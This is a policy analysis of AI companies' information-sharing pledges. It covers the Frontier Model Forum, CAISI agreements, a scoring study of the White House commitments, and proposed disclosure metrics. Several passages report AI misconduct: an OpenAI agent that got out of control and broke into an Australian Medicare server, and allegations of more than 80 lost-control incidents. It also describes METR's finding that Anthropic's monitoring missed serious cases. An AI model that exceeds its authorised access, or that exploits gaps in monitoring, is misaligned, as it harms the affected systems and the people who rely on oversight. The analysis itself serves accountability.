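For the next 29 days, OpenAI failed to share its findings with the agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give them a detailed account when its investigation was complete, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Forum wants deadlines to allow for similarly thorough analysis, but here the delay left a government server open to the same attack for another month. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

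It is worth checking which of the channels in this section could have carried the news.

OpenAI could have used the Forum's exchange to tell the other five developers, whose agents might have been doing similar things, but Australia has no access to it. OpenAI could also have reported voluntarily to CAISI, which might have alerted the Australians, but neither was required to do so. California's law did not apply because nobody died or was injured, and its provision on who may receive reports would not have allowed the state to send one abroad. The EU's AI Office is responsible for incidents that concern Europe. The AI-ISAC did not exist, and its members would have been American.

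OpenAI reported the software flaw in the ordinary way, by writing to an inbox for public tip-offs that Services Australia checked once a day. This is a sensible way for a stranger to report a weakness, but it was a poor choice for a company whose own agent had already exploited it. The message arrived among all the other tip-offs and gave no sign that ministers might need to know.

OpenAI should have called the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, and the security chief at Services Australia within a day or two of recording the breach. It could then have told Australia's AI Safety Institute, which would want to know how the agent got out of control. None of this required a new institution or law. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that staff had seen "a technical situation" and wanted to contact technical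 counterparts, but that in retrospect it would have been better to tell government officials directly, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

The government added to the delay. The email offered a briefing, but Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, says the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, wrote that the breach exposed gaps in the country's own cyber defences. The Forum's May brief distinguishes between having a way to receive reports and being able to act on them. Australia had an inbox, but nobody had decided in advance who should be alerted if an AI company wrote to it.

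Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI has since promised to report such incidents immediately, and the Australian government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

OpenAI had signed a promise to work toward sharing information on risks with governments, belonged to the Forum, and had an agreement with CAISI. But it had no rule on whom its security staff should contact, and how soon, when one of its agents attacked a foreign government. The case suggests that a lack of institutions was not the pledge's main weakness.

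### What companies publish

Researchers and civil society groups have no equivalent of CAISI's agreements. They depend mostly on what companies choose to publish.

The most useful regular publications are threat reports, which describe how criminals and governments misuse a company's models. Meserole's testimony relies heavily on them. Google reported in November 2025 that attackers had built the first known malware that uses an AI model to write harmful code while the malware is running. Anthropic described relatively unskilled criminals who developed and sold ransomware using AI. Outside experts can compare these reports over time to see which kinds of attack are becoming easier.

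A company chooses which cases to include in its threat reports. It is likely to choose ones in which it caught the attacker, so readers learn little about the attacks it missed. The number of published cases is therefore a poor estimate of how much misuse there is.

The Frontier Model Forum publishes briefs on testing, safeguards and risk management that anyone can read. They are useful to a university group that wants to test a model properly, but they describe methods in general terms and do not include what members found when they applied those methods to particular models. The AI Safety Fund helps more directly by paying outside researchers to produce their own findings. However, a grant does not give researchers access to unreleased models, so much of this work has to rely on models already available to the public.

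In 2026, OpenAI began publishing cases in which its models misbehaved. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes one batch. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Fortune. Other developers can learn from them, and so can people who want to know how AI agents fail in practice.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If those include all 19 published cases, the public had heard about fewer than one in four. This comparison is rough because OpenAI and the attorney general may be counting different things, and some of the unpublished incidents were probably trivial. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a one-line entry for each incident, giving its date, its severity and whether it affected anyone outside the company.

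Watchdogs can sometimes use a company's promises to demand more information. The Midas Project, a civil society group, said in September that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this may have broken SB 53. This kind of checking works well for promises to publish, because outsiders can notice a missing document without secret information, but it cannot reveal whether a company has privately warned its rivals.

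European civil society groups have a more formal route through the AI Act's Advisory Forum, one of whose co-chairs comes from the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office briefed members on recent AI capabilities and incidents at the forum's November meeting. A briefing from a regulator may be more dependable than one from the companies, because the regulator can demand information and has less reason to flatter the industry.

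### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies can also show confidential material to an outside reviewer who then publishes a judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published such a judgement in October 2026 in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers had not intended. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mostly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Capabilities are growing, so the next release may not be safe even if the company's precautions stay the same.

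METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After reading them, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful academic who had read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

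Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security reasons rather than to protect its reputation. Details of what a monitoring system misses could help people evade it, or perhaps help a future model that has read the report. Anthropic also let METR see the examples and publish its criticism, which is more than most companies have done. But a summary that leaves out hazardous details should still give readers the right overall impression. Anthropic could have written that its monitoring had missed some serious cases without describing them.

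Anthropic chose to take part in this arrangement, and a company that expected a bad review could decline. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about examples they cannot check. They have more reason to trust it than a company's own statement, since METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. One reviewer is still weak grounds for trust, because a second group with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. California's planned public reports and the Forum's published updates involve no comparable outside judgement.

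### Research behind closed doors

Some AI safety researchers complain that companies keep too much of their research to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post by a participant in a training programme for such researchers, reports that, according to multiple sources, frontier companies keep at least some safety research internal. The author is confident that this happens but much less sure why, and allows that there may be many harmless explanations. For example, a team may not have time to turn a rough result into a paper. Less innocently, a company may want to avoid headlines about its own model's flaws.

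The usual defence of private channels is that they let companies share more than they otherwise would. A lawyer or press officer who would never approve a public paper on a model's dangerous behaviour might approve a confidential note to five other companies. The note would not embarrass the company in the press, and it would go to the people best placed to use it.

The Forum could be right that sharing has increased even if academics are right that they receive less. Suppose a company makes 100 safety findings a year, publishes 30 and keeps 70 to itself. It then joins a private exchange and sends its rivals 40 of the findings it used to keep. Rivals now receive 70 findings, and outsiders still receive 30. But the exchange also gives the company an easy alternative to publishing. If it moves 10 of its 30 public findings into the exchange, rivals still receive 70, more than twice as many as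 before it joined, while everyone else receives 20, a third fewer.

Nobody outside the companies has the figures to tell which of these has happened. The Forum's early briefings drew on published work, so they did not reduce the information available to the public, but it is unknown how much of the information members have exchanged since then would otherwise have become public.

Private sharing is better for a working jailbreak that nobody has fixed, but there is much less reason for secrecy about research on whether a safety method works. If a company finds that its monitoring misses a fifth of dangerous actions, publishing that figure would give attackers little help and would show governments and researchers that they should not rely on monitoring alone. However, the company would prefer to keep such a finding quiet.

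Outside readers can also catch mistakes that six companies with similar methods might all make. OpenAI's own staff caught the grading errors in its 2025 tests of Claude. But when companies share results confidentially, fewer people can notice an error, and the companies that receive a flawed result may build it into their own tests before anyone notices.

Companies can share most findings more widely over time. A company could send a jailbreak to the other developers and to CAISI on the first day, allow 90 days for repairs, and then publish a description that leaves out the exact wording. This would be a version of the responsible disclosure that the Forum's founders promised in July 2023.

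## Judging whether the pledge was kept

Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept their White House commitments. They scored all sixteen signatories on information that was public by 31 December 2024. The companies earned 53% of the available points for information sharing. But nearly half of the points they earned were for joining a consortium, so the score is weak evidence of whether any company warned anyone of a danger.

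### How the study worked

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage in them. With 16 companies, that made 480 items to score. They read the companies' blog posts, technical reports and safety policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company earned a point only if public evidence showed that it had done what the indicator described.

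Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each. Two people flipping coins would agree about half the time, so the scorers were roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments, which is plausible given how differently other careful readers have interpreted the second commitment.

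The average score across all eight commitments was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

Four of the indicators concern the information-sharing pledge.

| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with companies | Sharing non-public information, mainly for safety and not as part of a commercial deal | 9 | 56.3% |
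| Sharing with government | Sharing non-public information through a lasting arrangement | 2 | 12.5% |
| A forum | Joining a body that develops safety standards and best practices | 16 | 100% |
| A forum that shares risk information | Belonging to a body that restricts who can join and how members use sensitive information | 7 | 43.8% |

The companies earned 9 + 2 + 16 + 7 = 34 of 64 possible points, or 53%. Without the third indicator, they would have earned 18 of 48, or 38%. If all sixteen had joined the consortium but shared no information, they would still have scored 25%.

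### Where the points came from

The study's appendices give a score for each company and usually a reason for it.

| Company | Shares with companies | Shares with government | Forum | Forum shares risk information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| IBM, Salesforce, Scale AI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Stability AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
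| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Scale AI's first point appears to be a mistake. It is included in the chart of scores, but according to the written explanation, Scale AI did not earn it because its partnerships with other companies were commercial. The correct count for sharing with companies is probably 8, which would make the total 33 of 64, or 52%.

Wang and colleagues gave each of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum a point for sharing information with companies, on the grounds that it belonged to the Forum and that the Forum facilitates sharing. They gave each company another point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Membership therefore earned each company two points, and neither required evidence that the company itself had ever shared anything.

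These points were also given early, since the evidence ends in December 2024, three months before the members announced their sharing agreement. The Forum had said its members were sharing lessons learned, but the researchers' criterion required a forum that restricts what members do with sensitive information. The public first heard of such restrictions in March 2025.

IBM and Salesforce earned their point by belonging to the AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development. This seems inconsistent with the score for Inflection, which got no credit for its involvement in the Partnership on AI because that did not appear to include private sharing between companies. The explanations for IBM and Salesforce mention only their membership and give no indication that the AI Alliance includes such sharing.

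Stability AI earned its point for committing to share information about child sexual abuse material, a trust and safety risk that the Forum's three categories omit. But this commitment is another promise, so it is weak evidence that the company kept its White House pledge.

The two points for sharing with government are better justified. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, and anyone testing an unreleased model learns something the public doesn't know. The researchers rejected weaker evidence, including Cohere's participation in a US Senate forum and Microsoft's sales to federal agencies.

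They also rejected Meta's claim that it had kept the pledge by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, because they counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. That rule is sensible for warnings between companies, but the White House fact sheet also promised sharing with academia and civil society, and most academics and campaigners learn about a model only from published material. None of the four indicators measures what those two groups received.

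### Errors in both directions

This method would give a company no points for privately briefing CAISI every month on what its unreleased models can do. It would give a company two points for Forum membership even if that company only attended meetings and never shared a finding.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, that the companies promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, and so could have kept the others in private. They defend their scoring on the grounds that the companies made their promises publicly and control their own scores by deciding what to disclose. This is a fair defence of the scores as a measure of whether the public can verify the pledge. As a measure of whether companies kept it, the 12.5% score for sharing with government is probably too low, and the 56.3% score for sharing with companies may well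 be too high.

The method also doesn't deduct points, so a company that did one thing that fitted a commitment and another that contradicted it still got the point. The researchers wanted a consistent baseline, but a company with one good arrangement and a serious failure to warn would score the same as one with only the good arrangement.

Forum members averaged 74.4% across all 30 indicators, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The points earned for membership itself explain very little of this gap. If all four information-sharing indicators are removed, the members average 73.1% and the others 41.5%, so the gap narrows only from about 34 percentage points to 32.

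The members' higher scores are poor evidence that joining the Forum makes a company behave better. Members probably score higher because they include the largest AI developers, which have the most models to document and the most staff to document them. The Forum also admits only companies that publish their safety guidelines, a practice that raises a company's score in the study.

Signing early does not seem to explain the gap either. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September ones 44.6%, but six of the seven July signatories are now in the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Inflection is only one company, but its score looks much closer to those of the other companies outside the Forum.

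### What the companies said when asked

In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had carried out each commitment. All except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies described steps to test models for dangers and watermark their output, as well as investments in safety research. Heikkilä found less evidence of progress on information sharing.

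A journalist's questions could have revealed sharing that was never made public. For example, a company could have replied that it had warned its rivals about five jailbreaks that year, without describing any of them. The companies had good reason to present themselves well, so the thin evidence on this commitment suggests that they had little to report. This fits the Forum's timeline, since its members and their lawyers were still working on the sharing agreement. However, the replies were brief, and a cautious press office might have left out real exchanges.

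Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reached a similar verdict on the commitments as a whole, calling the companies' adherence "patchy" after one year.

### The same four tests in late 2026

Much has happened since the study's cut-off, but most of it would not change a score.

| Later event | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| The Forum's members sign a sharing agreement (March 2025) and the Forum reports that they have used it (February 2026) | None, because all six already had both points |
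| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models (2025) | None, because both already had the point for sharing with companies |
| Google and Microsoft agree to give CAISI access to their models (May 2026) | Each gains the point for sharing with government |
| The White House completes its framework for reviewing new models (August 2026) | None, because it is unpublished |
| California and the EU require reports of serious incidents (2026) | Probably none, because obeying a reporting law is different from keeping a voluntary promise |
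| OpenAI takes 83 days to tell Australia that its agent broke into a Medicare server (2026) | None, because the method does not subtract points |

With Scale AI's score corrected, eight companies would earn the point for sharing with other companies and four would earn the point for sharing with government. All sixteen would keep the point for a forum, since the pledge was to "establish or join" one, which a company only has to do once. Seven would still earn the point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. The total would be 35 of 64 points, or 55%, compared with a corrected 52% at the end of 2024. A stricter scorer might remove the points that rest on the AI Alliance and on Stability AI's further promise, which would leave 32 points, or 50%.

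A rise of three percentage points understates how much changed in those two years. By February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum could report actual exchanges between its members under a signed agreement. This is much better evidence for the members' points, but it could not raise their yes-or-no scores because they already had those points.

The evidence still covers the Forum's members only as a group, so outsiders cannot score Meta or Amazon separately. When the Forum says that its "member firms" have shared information, it could mean that all six contributed equally or that two contributed nearly everything.

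Sharing with government is also hard to score because Meserole did not name the developers that have their own voluntary channels to the US government. Amazon and Meta may have channels that would earn them the point. Amazon allegedly found the jailbreak that led the government to shut down Claude Fable 5, but even if it did warn officials, a single warning would not show that it has a lasting arrangement for sharing information.

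The White House's review framework might eventually lead to more companies earning the point for this pledge. Until the White House publishes it, outsiders cannot tell which companies are participating or what they must share.

OpenAI would keep its score of four out of four. It has an agreement with CAISI and belongs to the Forum, but it waited at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach before telling the agency whose server was open to attack. A useful test would have to cover both OpenAI's ties to these bodies and its delay in reporting the breach.

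### Four numbers that would settle more

The pledge is supposed to get warnings to people who can act on them. A better test would be how many findings a company shared, how fast, with whom, and what the recipients fixed as a result. This information could be published once a year as totals for all the Forum's members.

| Measure | What to count | How a company could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Serious findings confirmed, and how many of them the company shared | Calling few findings serious, or splitting one jailbreak into ten |
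| Speed | Days from confirming a finding to telling the recipient, including the median and the slowest case | Putting off the confirmation |
| Recipients | Findings sent to other developers, governments, affected organisations and outside researchers | Counting a vague summary as a warning |
| Fixes | Recipients that had the same problem, and how many repaired it | Claiming credit for a repair that was already under way |

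For example, suppose the six members confirm 80 serious findings in a year and share 48 of them with each other. The median delay is 12 days and the longest is 95. They tell governments about 20 of the findings and warn affected organisations about 5. Each shared finding goes to the five other members, making 240 warnings. In 90 cases the recipient discovers that its own model has the same problem, and it fixes the problem in 72 of them.

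A reader would learn that the members kept 32 serious findings from each other, that at least one warning took more than three months, and that 18 known problems were still open.

The number of findings withheld is as important as the number shared. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the 48 findings shared were nearly all the companies had or almost none. The number withheld is also the easiest figure to manipulate, because each company decides what is serious. A common severity scale would help, and the Forum's new framework for rating jailbreaks could provide one for cyberattacks.

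Meserole's advice to put signal before volume is a good reason to be wary of counting. If a company looked better for every message it sent, its rivals would soon receive hundreds of trivial ones. This is an argument against publishing only the first number. The fourth number is much harder to inflate this way, because a warning that no recipient needs does not lead to a fix.

Fixes are also an imperfect measure, because a dangerous capability may have no fix, and the right response to a warning may be more testing or a delayed release. In those cases, the Forum could count the recipients that ran new tests because of the warning. It should not count delayed releases, because that would give antitrust plaintiffs an annual total of how often competitors held back products after talking to each other.

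If the members shared only one capability of concern in a year, publishing that figure might lead journalists to guess which company had found it. The Forum could publish "between one and five" instead, and wait a year before releasing details. It should still report zero separately, because the public does not know whether members have ever shared a specific warning of this kind.

All of this is practical, since nearly all the necessary information is already public for two cases from the exchange between companies and governments. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but it took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare flaw. Readers can tell from this that the first exchange went well and the second did not. No warning between two members of the Forum has an equivalent public record.

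In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called the results of its first year "promising" and said it would share further updates and lessons. It runs the exchange, so it could probably compile the number of shared items and their recipients with little help from its members. The members would have to supply the rest, and an outside auditor would have to check a sample against their internal records. Without that check, the public would have more detailed figures but would still be relying on the companies' word.

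Wang and colleagues similarly recommended that voluntary commitments in general have precise goals, stated evidence of completion, and different duties for companies with different businesses. They also suggested that companies publish a report six months after signing. Different duties make sense here because Salesforce and OpenAI can't reasonably be expected to find the same number of dangerous capabilities.

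The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might judge whether companies kept the pledge. According to 李, it would specify how each company should carry out its earlier voluntary commitments. That could finally give the pledge a definition of success. But three of the companies being judged would help write that definition, and the first round of assessments is not expected to cover Meta.

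### Whether the pledge made a difference

Even perfect figures on sharing would not establish whether the pledge caused any of it. If the Forum's members shared 48 findings in a year but would have shared 45 without the White House commitments, the pledge contributed three. Wang and colleagues measured what companies had done by a certain date, and they say companies should also report whether their promises changed their behaviour.

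One way to judge the pledge is to compare companies that signed it with companies that did not. xAI never signed, yet it agreed at the same time as Google and Microsoft to let CAISI test its models. Ten companies signed but never joined the Forum's exchange. So a company could share with the government without signing, and signing did not ensure that it joined the main channel for sharing with rivals. The comparison is limited because the White House chose whom to invite and xAI was brand new in July 2023.

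Other promises make it harder to tell whether the White House commitments changed how much companies share. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and nine of the White House signatories, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. One aim of those commitments was sufficient transparency to people outside the companies. If Google shares more in 2026 than in 2023, either set of commitments could be the reason, and so could commercial interest. Companies that are losing money to distillation, for example, would want to share information about it even if they had made no commitment to the White House.

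Biden left office in January 2025, and his successor rescinded the executive order that had built on the commitments. The Forum's companies announced their agreement on information sharing about two months later, which suggests they had reasons other than pressure from the White House. But they had begun the work in early 2024, when the pledge was fresh and Biden was still president, and may simply have finished what they had started.

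Private documents probably contain better evidence. Early drafts of the Forum's founding documents would show whether information sharing was one of its aims before the White House raised the subject. A 2023 budget request that cited the pledge as a reason to hire staff would be good evidence of an effect, as would an email in which a lawyer approved a disclosure because of it. Records of the negotiations could show which clauses the companies proposed. Under US law, people can start requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, five years after he left office, although exemptions may keep some of them closed.

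The pledge may have influenced the government more than the companies. Biden's executive order built on the commitments, and NIST set up its safety consortium in response to that order. All sixteen companies then joined the consortium, which is why they scored 100% on one of the four indicators, the one that required the least sharing. This is the clearest link between the pledge and a later event, though officials might well have written the same order without the pledge.
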